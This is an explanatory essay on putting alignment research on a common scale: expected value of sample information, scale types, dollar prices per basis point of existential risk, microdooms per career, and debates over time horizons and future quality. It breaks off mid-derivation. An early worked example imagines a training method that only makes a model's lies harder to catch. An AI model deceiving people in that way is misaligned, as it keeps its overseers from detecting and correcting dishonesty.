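# Measuring the value of alignment research on a common scale

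## What a common scale for research is, and what it is used for

Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. It is one part of AI safety, a field that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. A year of alignment research can produce things as different as a proof, a training method that failed, a new test for deception, or a newly trained researcher.

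Funders mostly choose between such things by judgment. A common scale is an attempt to choose with numbers, by giving every product a value in one unit. A funder can then ask whether a proof is worth more than a test, and sometimes how many times more. The unit can be lives, dollars or the value of one more trained researcher. The unit closest to the concern behind much of this research is a change in existential risk, the probability of an event that kills humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Authors define existential risk differently. For simplicity, NunoSempere (2026) considers only extinction in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*.

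A single project can shift that probability only slightly, so writers on the subject measure the change in basis points. One basis point (bp) is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a project that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99% is worth 1 bp. Basis points measure the absolute reduction in risk, so removing one hundredth of a 10% risk is worth 10 bp, while removing one hundredth of a 1% risk is worth 1 bp. Some writers use a smaller unit, the microdoom, a one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe; 100 microdooms make a basis point.

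Nobody can directly measure how many basis points of risk a project removes. A randomized trial would need several copies of the world, some with the project and some without, and as NunoSempere notes, nobody can create those copies. Every estimate in basis points therefore rests on a chain of reasoning from the research to the risk.

### From a finding to a value

The chain runs from a result to a changed belief, a changed decision and a changed outcome. Suppose a team discovers that a training method meant to stop models from lying only makes the lies harder to catch. A company that had planned to use the method now doubts it, trains its next model differently, and releases a model that is less likely to deceive people. The value of the discovery is the difference between that outcome and what would have happened without it. This value depends on who learns of the result and what they were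 about to do. If the company had already dropped the method because it cost too much, the same discovery would have been worth nothing by this route, however sound the work.

Health economists have used this idea for decades under the name "value of information". Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, state its central principle, that information has value only if it changes the decision. Researchers can check this principle directly in a simulation. *CrashGym* (2026) lets AI agents run experiments on artificial market crashes before they choose an intervention, and measures the value of the experiments by how much they reduce regret, the gap between the chosen intervention and the best one available. No such check is possible for existential risk, so the value has to be an expectation, calculated before anyone knows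 the outcome.

Some research fits the chain awkwardly. A new safety technique may tell a company little about its existing options but give it a better one, and its value is then how much better that option is than the best of the old ones. A trained researcher is worth as much as their later results. Much research also mainly influences other researchers. David Reinstein commented on NunoSempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), an experiment in which six researchers compared the value of 15 documents, that a model built on funding and policy decisions would miss a study's effect on other researchers and on decision makers who are hard to trace. A researcher's choice of what to study next is in principle a decision like any other, but nobody can list all of those choices, and an estimate that leaves them out will usually be wrong by an unknown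 amount.

### A fund choosing between two agendas

Suppose a fund can back one of two research agendas. The fund gives Agenda A even odds of working. If A works, it cuts existential risk by 4 bp, and if it fails, it does nothing. Agenda B cuts the risk by 1.5 bp for certain. With no other information, the fund picks A, which is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 bp on average.

Now someone offers the fund a test of A's central assumption, perhaps a small experiment on current models. The test is right 80% of the time, whether or not A would work. Since A has even odds of working, the test is equally likely to give a good or a bad result.

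- After a good result, the chance that A works rises to 0.8. A is worth 3.2 bp and the fund backs it.
- After a bad result, the chance falls to 0.2. A is worth only 0.8 bp and the fund switches to B, for 1.5 bp.

The average over the two results is 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.35 bp. Without the test the fund could expect 2 bp, so the test is worth 0.35 bp. That figure is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which is how much better the fund can expect its decision to turn out if it runs an imperfect experiment first. Write d for a decision, V(d) for the value of its outcome, x for the result of the experiment and E for an average weighted by probability. Then

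EVSI = E_x [ max_d E( V(d) | x ) ] − max_d E( V(d) )

The last term is the best the fund can do with what it knows today. The term before it is the best the fund can do after seeing a result, averaged over all the results it might see. *General-Purpose Methods for Simulating Survival Data* describes the same steps for medical trials, where the decision is which treatment to recommend and the analyst simulates many possible data sets to get the average.

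All of the 0.35 bp comes from the bad result, because the good one doesn't change the fund's decision. With probability 0.4, the result is bad and the fund avoids an agenda that would have failed, which gains 1.5 bp; with probability 0.1, it is bad and the fund avoids an agenda that would have worked, which loses 2.5 bp. The expected gain is 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.35 bp.

A weaker test could be worth nothing. The fund will abandon A only if the chance that A works drops below 37.5%, the point at which A and B are equal. A test that is right 60% of the time can lower that chance only to 40%, which wouldn't change the fund's choice, so its EVSI is zero. EVSI rises above zero once accuracy passes 62.5% and reaches 0.75 bp for a perfect test. Because the figure for a perfect test is only an upper bound on the value of research, *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for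 companies considering trial runs of AI, requires that every EVSI figure be reported with the experiment it describes. Under that framework, a trial run that records a system's errors but not its benefits has an EVSI of zero on the question of benefit.

The formula gives its answer in whatever unit V is measured in. If V is in microdooms, the test is worth 35 microdooms; if V is in lives, with 8 billion people at stake, the test is worth 280,000 lives in expectation. Jackson and colleagues use strokes. In their example, an authority will adopt a policy to halve transport pollution only if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The present estimate is 375, with a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 800, so the authority does not adopt the policy. More research is valuable because the true number may be above 500, and the formula expresses that value as a number of strokes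 prevented.

### What the choice of scale can change

Only some changes to the fund's numbers would change its decision. The table shows what the fund would choose after each of three changes to the value of every possible outcome.

| Values in | Agenda A, average | Agenda B | First choice | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis points | 2 | 1.5 | A | 0.35 |
| Basis points × 100 | 200 | 150 | A | 35 |
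| Basis points + 10 | 12 | 11.5 | A | 0.35 |
| Square root of basis points | 1 | 1.22 | B | 0.19 |

Multiplying by a positive constant changes only the size of the unit. Adding a constant moves the zero, which doesn't affect the choice or the value of the test but does change ratios. A is a third better than B in basis points, but only about 4% better after the fund adds 10 to every outcome. Taking square roots keeps all the outcomes in the same order but changes the first choice to B.

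A rating scale can do this without anyone intending it. A reviewer might give 10 out of 10 to a success for A, 0 to a failure, and 6 to B's certain 1.5 bp. B would score 3.75 if the ratings were proportional to basis points. The reviewer has compressed the top of the scale, much as a square root does, so A averages 5 and ranks below B.

The reviewer could be defended as cautious, but caution is hard to justify when outcomes are measured in basis points of catastrophe risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a scale of value from a person's attitude to gambles. They used the lowest chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, that the person would accept in place of a middling one. A fund that gives up B for any chance at A above 37.5% values outcomes in proportion to basis points. A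 fund that requires a 61% chance values them in proportion to the square root of basis points, which is also coherent. But an even chance of a 4 bp cut is a 2 bp cut in the overall probability of catastrophe, and a fund that cares only about whether the catastrophe happens should prefer whichever option cuts that probability more.

The standard terms for these differences come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorts scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, records only order, so any change that preserves order is allowed. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also records the size of gaps, so one can multiply the numbers by a positive constant and add any constant. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one can only multiply by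 a positive constant. Saying that one piece of research is "twice as valuable" as another requires at least a ratio scale.

Averaging over uncertain outcomes requires at least an interval scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble has even odds of outcomes scored 2 and 4, and another has even odds of outcomes scored 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. If the scores record only order, the 5 could just as well be a 10, which would raise the second average to 5 and reverse the ranking of the gambles.

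Much of the scoring in AI safety is of this weaker kind. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) produced what they describe as the first quantitative ranking of technical research areas in the field. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated some of 105 areas from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving the area would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress). An area's "promise" is its mean importance times its mean tractability. But a 5 means "strongly agree", and nobody has shown that the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" equals the step from "neutral" to "agree".

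Multiplying the two means takes a further assumption, because the product depends on where the scale puts zero. Research on the reasoning of large language models scored 5.00 × 3.50 = 17.5, and research on evaluation methods scored 4.14 × 4.20 = 17.4. If the survey had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, the products would be 10.00 and 10.05, and the order would reverse. Both gaps are tiny, and O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional; some areas near the top had only three or four raters. Stevens did not object to averaging ordinal scores, since it often leads to fruitful results. The survey is a reasonable way to find the areas that experts favor, but it cannot show that an area with a promise of 20 deserves twice as much money as an area with 10.

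Grantmakers use ratings too. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to reduce global catastrophic risks. Its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes how fund managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average score clears a threshold, which was 2.9 in August 2023. The managers try to judge whether a grant will clear the threshold, not to track its expected cost-effectiveness, so scores far from the threshold are imprecise. The scores are good enough for deciding whether to fund a grant, but a score of 4 does not mean a grant is twice as valuable as one that scores 2.

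### Three uses of a scale

How strong a scale has to be depends on the question.

Ranking experiments is the least demanding use. If several tests cost the same, the fund can run the one with the highest EVSI. An interval scale for outcomes is enough for this, because EVSI is a difference between two values, and differences on an interval scale have a true zero. Stevens notes the same about time, where one period can be twice as long as another even though no date is twice another date. The fund does need a single scale for all the tests, because it cannot rank a test valued in basis points against one valued in published papers.

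To judge whether research is worth its cost, a fund also needs to know how much it would pay for one unit of benefit. If the 80% test costs $0.2 million, it is worth running only if a basis point is worth more than 0.2 / 0.35, or about $0.57 million. The benefit must be a true difference in basis points or another unit that has a price; the 0.19 in the last row of the table has no price. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on which treatments the health service should fund, uses £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of life in full health. No institution has set a price for existential risk, and estimates range from millions to billions of dollars per basis point.

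The price of a basis point also matters when choosing between two tests with different costs. Suppose a perfect test of agenda A costs $1 million and is worth 0.75 bp, while the cheap test costs $0.2 million and is worth 0.35 bp. The extra 0.4 bp costs $0.8 million, so the perfect test is the better buy only if a basis point is worth more than $2 million. Dividing EVSI by cost would favor the cheap test whatever the price of a basis point, and ranking by EVSI alone would always favor the perfect one.

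Comparing research with other good causes is the most demanding use of a common scale. Claiming that an alignment grant does ten times as much good as the same money spent on malaria nets requires a ratio scale that covers both, with zero meaning "no different from what would have happened anyway". Basis points of existential risk don't measure the good that nets do, so the analyst has to convert both sides into something like lives or dollars. A fair rate of exchange may not always exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a person should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. NunoSempere warns that confusing two questions has probably inflated the valuations of some projects. A funder choosing between causes should ask what a basis point is worth at the going price of saving a life, while one that has already settled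 on existential risk should ask how cheaply it can buy a basis point elsewhere.

Three difficulties recur in all of these uses. First, many inputs are arbitrary. The even odds on agenda A are only the fund's guess, and at odds of one in three its first choice would have been B. Second, double counting occurs when evaluators credit the same benefit to several pieces of work, for example by giving the full 0.35 bp to each of two tests that prompt the same switch from A to B. Third, the EVSI formula leaves out sign uncertainty, which is not knowing whether a piece of research does more good than harm. A fund can always ignore a result, so it never expects to lose by having it, but other people may use the same result to build something dangerous.

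## Basis points of existential risk and their price in dollars

In November 2021 Linch Zhang asked members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, how much they would pay to cut existential risk by 0.01%, or one basis point. An answer can help research groups choose projects. If a basis point is worth $100 million, and asteroids pose a one-in-a-million risk this century, then removing the whole asteroid risk is worth about $1 million. A group that expects every realistic asteroid project to cost far more than that can work on something else.

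Zhang defined an existential catastrophe as one that would permanently keep the value of the future below half of what it could otherwise be. Human extinction would qualify, and a permanent world dictatorship might.

Zhang was comfortable funding a project that reduced existential risk by one basis point for about $100 million, provided the estimate was solid. At $300 million, Zhang leaned towards funding if the project couldn't wait. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly against funding, though such a project might still deserve research and seed money. NunoSempere summarizes the answer as $100 million to $1 billion per basis point.

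The figures came mostly from watching other funders. Zhang knew of a project, which Zhang declined to name, that people had become willing to fund over a few years without learning much new about it. Its cost per basis point therefore looked close to the going rate. Zhang then raised the price because grantmakers probably credited the project with less risk reduction than Zhang did, and because the movement might have more money later. A friend of Zhang's reached a slightly lower number by dividing all the movement's money by all the remaining risk, then adjusting for the fact that the last dollar buys less than the average one.

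In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the estimates were off-the-cuff and not at all robust. Zhang feared an information cascade, in which people adopt a number because others have adopted it. The fear was reasonable, because NunoSempere reports that Thomas Kwa worked backwards from Zhang's figure to produce an unpublished price list for the movement's projects, and a charity evaluator later proposed a tentative standard of £750 million per basis point because that was the median of the published answers.

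### Rival answers

Other people answered Zhang with very different arithmetic.

| Starting point | Arithmetic | Price of 1 bp |
|---|---|---|
| Present lives, at the cost of saving one | 7 billion × 0.0001 × $5,000 | $3.5 billion |
| The same, plus future people discounted at 5% a year | $3.5 billion ÷ 0.05 | $70 billion |
| An assumed advantage of 10 to 100 times over global health | 8 billion × 0.0001 × $4,250, ÷ 100 or ÷ 10 | $34–340 million |
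| An estimated cost of saving the world | $200 trillion × 0.0001 | $20 billion |
| A guess at the damage from losing $2 billion | $2 billion ÷ 13 bp | $154 million |

The first answer, from a forum user called Khorton, ignores future generations. Khorton thought the true price could be higher, because killing everyone may be far more than twice as bad as killing half. Khorton thought it could also be lower, because work that takes several decades to have an effect saves fewer of the people alive now, and because the movement had far too little money to pay $3.5 billion for each basis point.

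NunoSempere's $70 billion answer accounts for future people by dividing by a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later years count for less. The result depends mostly on that rate. With 10 billion people valued at $10,000 each, a rate of 3% gives $333 billion per basis point, and a rate of 0.01% gives $100 trillion.

The $34–340 million answer doesn't independently support Zhang, because it starts from how much good Ben Todd expects grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to do, which is 10 to 100 times as much as grants to global health, and solves for the price that would make this true. The person who did the calculation called the method wrong. The calculation also counts only the lives that an extinction would end in the next century. If Todd's multiple already included future generations, the same reasoning would give a higher price.

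The $20 billion figure predates Zhang's question. It comes from Wiblin and Harris's interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), in which Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated a cost of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Zhang was puzzled because funders seemed to be turning down far cheaper projects. Another forum member replied that Cotra's estimate was for one kind of spending, research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy had studied it because it seemed robust and could absorb a great deal of money. Cotra regarded the estimate as a conservative lower bound on what the money could achieve, and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

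The $20 billion figure is an upper bound on the cost of a basis point because it comes from a lower bound on impact. Open Philanthropy expected to do at least this well, which makes the figure useful for comparing long-term causes with global health. One basis point is 800,000 present lives in expectation, so $20 billion comes to $25,000 a life, about five times what it costs to save a life with malaria nets. The comparison therefore depends on the donor's values, and at this cost reducing existential risk beats the nets only for a donor who also cares about future generations.

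The last row of the table comes from a thought experiment. Its author assumed that the movement had $50 billion and asked how much existential risk over the next hundred years would rise if some or all of it vanished. The author guessed that the risk would be 10% with all the money, 10.13% after a loss of $2 billion, and 17% after a loss of everything. On these numbers, the whole $50 billion removes 700 basis points of risk at an average of $71 million each, while the last $2 billion removes 13 at $154 million each. The inputs are still guesses, but they concern how much risk money can remove.

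The answer also depends on whether the question is about adding money or taking it away. One person first thought that $50 million, spent well, would buy a one-basis-point reduction in existential risk. They then asked themselves whether they would take $100 million away from existing organizations in exchange for the same reduction. They decided they would not, because the Long-Term Future Fund had spent less than $6 million in its history, and they lowered their price for well-spent money to $25 million.

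### What a basis point is worth and what to pay for it

NunoSempere explains much of this spread with an analogy. He estimated that good headphones gave him between $6,000 and $100,000 of value in productivity and mental health. He would pay $6,000 for a pair if he had no other option, but shops sell excellent headphones for less than $500, so paying that much would be a mistake.

Like the $6,000 figure, the $3.5 billion and $70 billion figures suit a funder who could otherwise save lives at about $5,000 each. Using the higher value that governments put on a life would raise both.

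How much a fund already committed to reducing existential risk should pay for a basis point depends on its budget and the projects available. A fund with $50 billion that paid $20 billion per basis point would run out of money after two and a half basis points. If enough projects offer a basis point for $150 million, the same money buys more than 300. The fund should start with the projects that cost the least per basis point and move to more expensive ones until the money is gone. The most it should pay for a basis point is what it pays in the last project it can afford. That limit rises if more money arrives and falls if someone finds cheaper projects, even if the value of survival stays the same.

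### Sempere's three thresholds

NunoSempere tried to find this price from first principles. He published the results in July 2026, but he did the work several years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive, and the inputs date from then.

| Threshold | Inputs | Price of 1 bp | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum to pay | $3–15 billion of capital; total risk of 7–30% | $5.4 million (mean) | Fund cheaper projects enthusiastically |
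| Technical safety research | 0.01–2% of risk removed so far; 300–10,000 people; $70,000–150,000 a year each; 3–7 years of work so far | $26.7 million (median) | Fund cheaper projects |
| Maximum to pay | 10–100 million people; $20,000–200,000 a year each; 5–50 years; risk falls from 100% to 0% | About $3 billion (median) | Reject dearer projects |

The minimum is based on the idea that it would be a good outcome if everyone trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money and brought the risk to zero. They should therefore be willing to pay at least the average price, which is total capital divided by total risk. Zhang's friend used the same method. With $50 billion and a risk of one in six, it gives $30 million per basis point instead of $5.4 million. The calculation doesn't include what any project achieves, so it can show what price the donors could afford but not whether any project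 can reduce risk at that price.

NunoSempere set the maximum by imagining the largest effort humanity could plausibly make against a threat less obvious than an approaching asteroid. The middle of each of his ranges gives about 32 million people earning $63,000 a year for 16 years. That comes to $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. If a small project costs more than this per basis point, scaling it up to all of humanity's effort would still not solve the problem. NunoSempere concedes that a small group of donors could in principle value the future more than humanity as a whole does, and rationally pay more. He treats a cost above the threshold as a warning of gross inefficiency.

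These two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 500, and most projects that anyone would seriously consider probably fall between them, so most decisions depend on the middle threshold. It is the cost of all AI safety work so far divided by the risk that this work has removed. The idea is that a funder can always pay for a few more talented researchers, for instance through MATS, a program that pairs them with mentors, so any other project should remove at least as much risk per dollar.

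The weakest input is the amount of risk removed. NunoSempere reasoned that the effect was above 0.01%, since it was not completely insignificant, and certainly below 5%, and settled on 2% as a reasonable upper limit. SoGive added that it suspected the risk removed was higher, the field smaller and the average career so far much shorter, all of which would lower the price. It also suspected that each researcher cost more, which would raise the price. The estimate leaves out any harm the field has done.

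Conversions into basis points are easy to get wrong. In an illustration from Rethink Priorities' model, spending $8–20 billion cuts risk by 0.6%. NunoSempere cites this as a price of $1.6–4 million per basis point, but 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the price is $133–333 million per basis point.

#### Why the mean is thousands of times the median

For technical safety research, NunoSempere's simulation gives a median price of $26.7 million and a mean of $93.8 billion. The mean is about 3,500 times the median because the simulation divides by a number that may be close to zero.

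Middle values for the other inputs put the cost of the field so far at roughly $800 million. Each basis point then cost $4 million if the field has removed 200 of them, $27 million if it has removed 30, and $800 million if it has removed only 1. If the field has removed only a ten-thousandth of a basis point, the price per basis point is $8 trillion. Including a one-in-a-thousand chance of that case adds $8 billion to the mean price and hardly moves the median.

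The exact mean has little significance. NunoSempere generally advises describing an uncertain probability with a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with 90% of its weight between 0.01% and 2% has so much weight near zero that the mean of its reciprocal is infinite. A simulation using this distribution will still produce a finite mean, but that mean will depend largely on the smallest values drawn and could be very different in a second run.

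A fund that wants to remove as much risk as possible should use the expected number of basis points removed per million dollars rather than this average. That measure puts the uncertain quantity in the numerator. In the simulation it is 0.136, or $7.4 million per expected basis point, which is well below the median price and a tiny fraction of the mean. All three prices come from the same inputs, but only the $7.4 million figure fits this fund's goal.

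### Microdooms per career

Three simple models from 2023 estimate how much one more career in AI safety reduces risk, without converting the result to dollars. All three assume that existential risk from AI is above 20%.

One model has diminishing returns. It supposes that a workforce of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. The benefit of n people is then

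20% × ln(n) / ln(100,000)

and with 350 people in the field, adding another gives about 0.2 / (350 × 11.5). That is roughly 0.00005, in line with the model's stated result of 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point.

The number of microdooms that one more career averts is inversely proportional to the size of the field. It is 25 when the field has 700 people, 5 at 3,500, and 1.7 at 10,000, the top of NunoSempere's range for the field's size. If a career means five years at $100,000 a year, averting a basis point of risk costs about $1 million when the field has 350 people and $29 million when it has 10,000.

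Another model assumes equal returns for everyone. If growth from 350 to 10,000 people removes 10 percentage points, each newcomer averts 10 microdooms.

The remaining model describes people already in the field. It assumes that 350 people have together reduced existential risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for nine tenths of the benefit. The mean is 286 microdooms averted per person, but the median is only 31 and the 90th percentile is 269. A funder supporting a typical researcher will therefore usually get much less than the mean, though the few exceptional researchers could still make the whole portfolio worthwhile.

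The accompanying argument concludes that one additional professional averts at least one microdoom under every model. That conclusion depends on the field's total effect. The logarithmic model implies that the field's first 350 people removed about 10 percentage points of risk, the same figure that the unequal model assumes. NunoSempere puts the total at between 0.01% and 2%, which averages 0.3 to 57 microdooms per person across 350 people. The microdoom models and NunoSempere's estimate therefore differ mostly in the field's total effect, which nobody has measured.

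According to a comment on the models, one advantage of microdooms is that people who disagree about the size of the future can still compare projects. Someone who expects 10^20 future people and someone who expects 10^40 can agree that a project averts 5 microdooms. A reply pointed out that this works only if both have the same period in mind.

### This century or all time

Most people who answered Zhang seem to have meant risk this century, but few said so. The period can greatly change the price. NunoSempere's lower estimate in 2021 was $99 billion for a single one-basis-point cut spread over a century, and $16 trillion for a one-basis-point cut in each year's risk.

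Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that confusion about the period has inflated the value of reducing risk. His main example is a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, there are 10^16 lives to come, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad objects that this holds only for cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the billion years. If the risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving N centuries is

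(1 − r)^N

and for large N this is nearly zero unless r is minute. A billion years is ten million centuries. To have even a one-basis-point chance of surviving that long, humanity would need a risk of less than one in a million per century. Many of the writers Thorstad discusses put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

Cutting the risk in this century alone is far easier, but the benefit is smaller. Getting through this century is worth the century itself plus all the later ones humanity can expect, which comes to 1/r centuries if the risk stays at r per century. At 20% per century, that is five centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one basis point therefore adds 0.0005 of a century, or 500 million years of life for a population of 10 billion. At 1% per century, the same cut adds 10 billion years of life. A basis point is worth less when the risk is high because the people it saves will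 probably face another catastrophe soon.

Thorstad applies this to a $250 billion biosecurity program, modeled by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, that would remove 1% of existing biological risk. Using their highest estimates of that risk, they calculated a cost of as little as 12.5 cents per year of life. Thorstad counts only the benefit within one century and includes all the other risks humanity faces. The cost per year of life is then $250 to $1,000 if total risk is 20% per century, and $13 to $50 if it is 1%. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100, so the program is more cost-effective than they are at 1% risk but less so at 20%.

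The program does badly partly because it pays $125 billion to $500 billion per basis point, for a total reduction of between half a basis point and two. Thorstad's benchmark values 500 million years of life at $50 billion, still far more than NunoSempere's price of $26.7 million per basis point. Thorstad's correction removes the astronomical numbers, but if alignment research really buys basis points for tens of millions of dollars, it remains a better purchase than malaria nets even with a 20% risk in every century.

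The strongest reply concerns the assumption that risk never falls. A comment on Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of posts based on the paper, gives an example in which the risk is 10% per century for ten centuries and one in a million per century after that. With Bostrom's billion people, removing a basis point of risk this century is worth about 39 billion lives in that example, compared with one million if the risk stayed at 10% forever. Even someone who gives the safer future only a 5% chance should value the basis point at nearly 2 billion lives.

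*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) quotes Carl Shulman's reasons to expect such a fall. Space settlements would protect humanity against local disasters, cheap detection and sterilization would stop pandemics, and aligned AI could block misaligned AI and enforce treaties for a very long time. Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching lasting safety of this kind, and notes that the opposing argument works only if we are nearly certain that it won't. These are predictions about technologies that don't yet exist, but his reply doesn't need all of them to come true, since even a modest chance of lasting safety would account for most of the expected value.

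The dispute matters less to a fund choosing between two alignment projects. If both reduce risk this century by the same route, whatever happens in later centuries multiplies their value by the same factor. The dispute matters a lot when the fund is comparing an alignment project with malaria nets, or with a project meant to lower risk permanently.

### Whether the future is all or nothing

A difficulty with counting basis points is that it treats every future as either a catastrophe or a success. Suppose one event would leave the future with 49% of its potential value and another would leave it with 51%. Under Zhang's definition, preventing a 1% chance of the first counts for 100 basis points, as much as preventing a 1% chance of extinction, while preventing a 1% chance of the second counts for none.

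One reader of Zhang's question suspected that the future will probably fall short of half its potential anyway, and wondered whether even extinction would then fit the definition. The reader proposed pricing a simpler event, such as an asteroid that has a 0.01% chance of causing extinction and that nobody else will notice. This is clearer, but deflecting the asteroid would lower total risk by slightly less than a basis point if humanity also faces other risks. With an independent risk of one in six, the reduction is only 0.83 bp, because the other catastrophe has a one-in-six chance of happening anyway.

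Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by William MacAskill and Phil Trammell, drops the assumption that survival guarantees a good future. It approximates the value of the future as S × F. S is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value, and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Their illustrative values are 80% for S and 10% for F. With these values, adding one percentage point to S adds 0.1% of the best feasible value, while adding one point to F adds 0.8%, eight times as much. Closing 1% of the gap between F and 100% adds 36 times as much value as closing 1% of the gap between S and 100%.

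The argument can hold even when the risk of catastrophe is high. In a reply to readers of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill notes that if F is 10%, a point of F is worth more than a point of S as long as risk this century is below 90%, though the advantage shrinks as risk rises. He is less sure that anyone knows how to raise F, and says this is the most likely reason for the case for working on it to fail.

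A low F reduces the value of two projects that affect only survival by the same proportion, so it does not by itself change their ranking. But Forethought also argues that basis points can differ in quality. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is 10% and the average risk is 20%. If a project prevents a catastrophe, it probably does so in the badly run world, because 95% of the catastrophes happen there. The expected F of the futures it saves is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, which makes a basis point of survival worth about a fifth of what one would calculate from the average F.

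The forum user Larks doubted that more dangerous worlds have worse futures. Competition between companies and countries increases the risk from AI, Larks argued, but it has also produced much of human progress, so a world that narrowly survives might be a very good one. Ben West added that much of the risk depends on technical facts, such as how hard alignment is, which have little to do with how well run the world is. MacAskill answered that if a project made the difference, alignment cannot have been impossibly hard. The world could have solved the problem but would have failed without that project, which suggests that something was wrong with that world. This argument has some force, but it supports only the direction of the adjustment. The factor of five comes entirely from the invented numbers, and West's point suggests that the real correlation is weaker than those numbers imply.

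Projects can also change survival and the quality of the future together. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) compares an action x with a baseline b in which the actor simply wastes the resources. If P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future when humanity avoids one, the gain from the action is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

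Basis points measure only the difference in the first term. Suppose forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from engineered weapons from 1% to 0%, but would also entrench authoritarian rule and reduce the value of the future by 5%. With K_b set to 1, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. A fund that counts basis points would credit the government with 100 basis points, although the net effect would be a loss equivalent to 400.

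The second term would hardly matter if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to one very high value, whatever anyone did. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy and examines three arguments for it. The first is that surviving societies might all converge on a nearly ideal form, but in the paper's counterexample an immortal dictator learns what is good and doesn't care. The second is that value might have a ceiling that most surviving societies reach. This does little to support Dichotomy if bad outcomes have no floor, since bad futures could still vary enormously. The third is that the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it have much value. This may be right, but different groups could divide the resources of space between them, and the value of the future would then rise smoothly with the share that goes to the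 best use.

Replies to *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, defend weaker positions. One holds that most changes that could permanently steer civilization away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of its potential value, so they count as existential catastrophes. Another argues that if space is divided among a vast number of groups, their differences will average out, making total value hard to influence. A third argues that, in practice, rival governments may agree not to end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent.

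The obvious alternative unit is one ten-thousandth of the value of the best feasible future. It would give the world government a negative score and let a fund compare survival with other improvements. But it would also require an estimate of F for every project. Forethought regards any F from 1% to 50% as reasonable, so the value of a basis point of survival in this unit could vary fiftyfold, before accounting for uncertainty about the project's effects.

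## Lives saved and the price put on a life

Basis points measure how much safer a project makes the world, but not how much good that does. Many estimates take a further step, counting the lives a project saves and putting a price on each one:

value = risk removed × people at stake × value per life

A one-basis-point cut saves 800,000 present lives in expectation. The most effective charities need about $5,000 to save a life, and at that price the cut is worth $4 billion. At $10 million a life, a figure that American regulators use, it is worth $8 trillion.

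People who use this formula disagree about every part of it. They may estimate the risk removed by a government program, a research field or one person. They may count one country's citizens, everyone alive, or everyone who might ever live as the people at stake.

### What the United States should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used the higher price to work out what share of its income the United States should devote to reducing that risk. He starts from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the dollar figure that governments use to value small cuts in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The VSL describes how people trade money against small risks, not the price at which anyone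 would sell their life.

On this basis, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. But the payment protects the rest of a person's life, and people can spread it over the years before the danger arrives. Over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP per person.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed home to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Jones treats this only as a suggestive benchmark, because there is little reason to think that 4% was the best amount.

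The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes, so Jones builds a model. A typical person has an income y and spends x of it on reducing risk, which leaves c = y − x to consume. Consumption gives the person well-being u(c). At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Otherwise the person enjoys the rest of their life, which is worth V, and a factor β discounts it because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to maximize

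u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V

The best choice satisfies what economists call a first-order condition:

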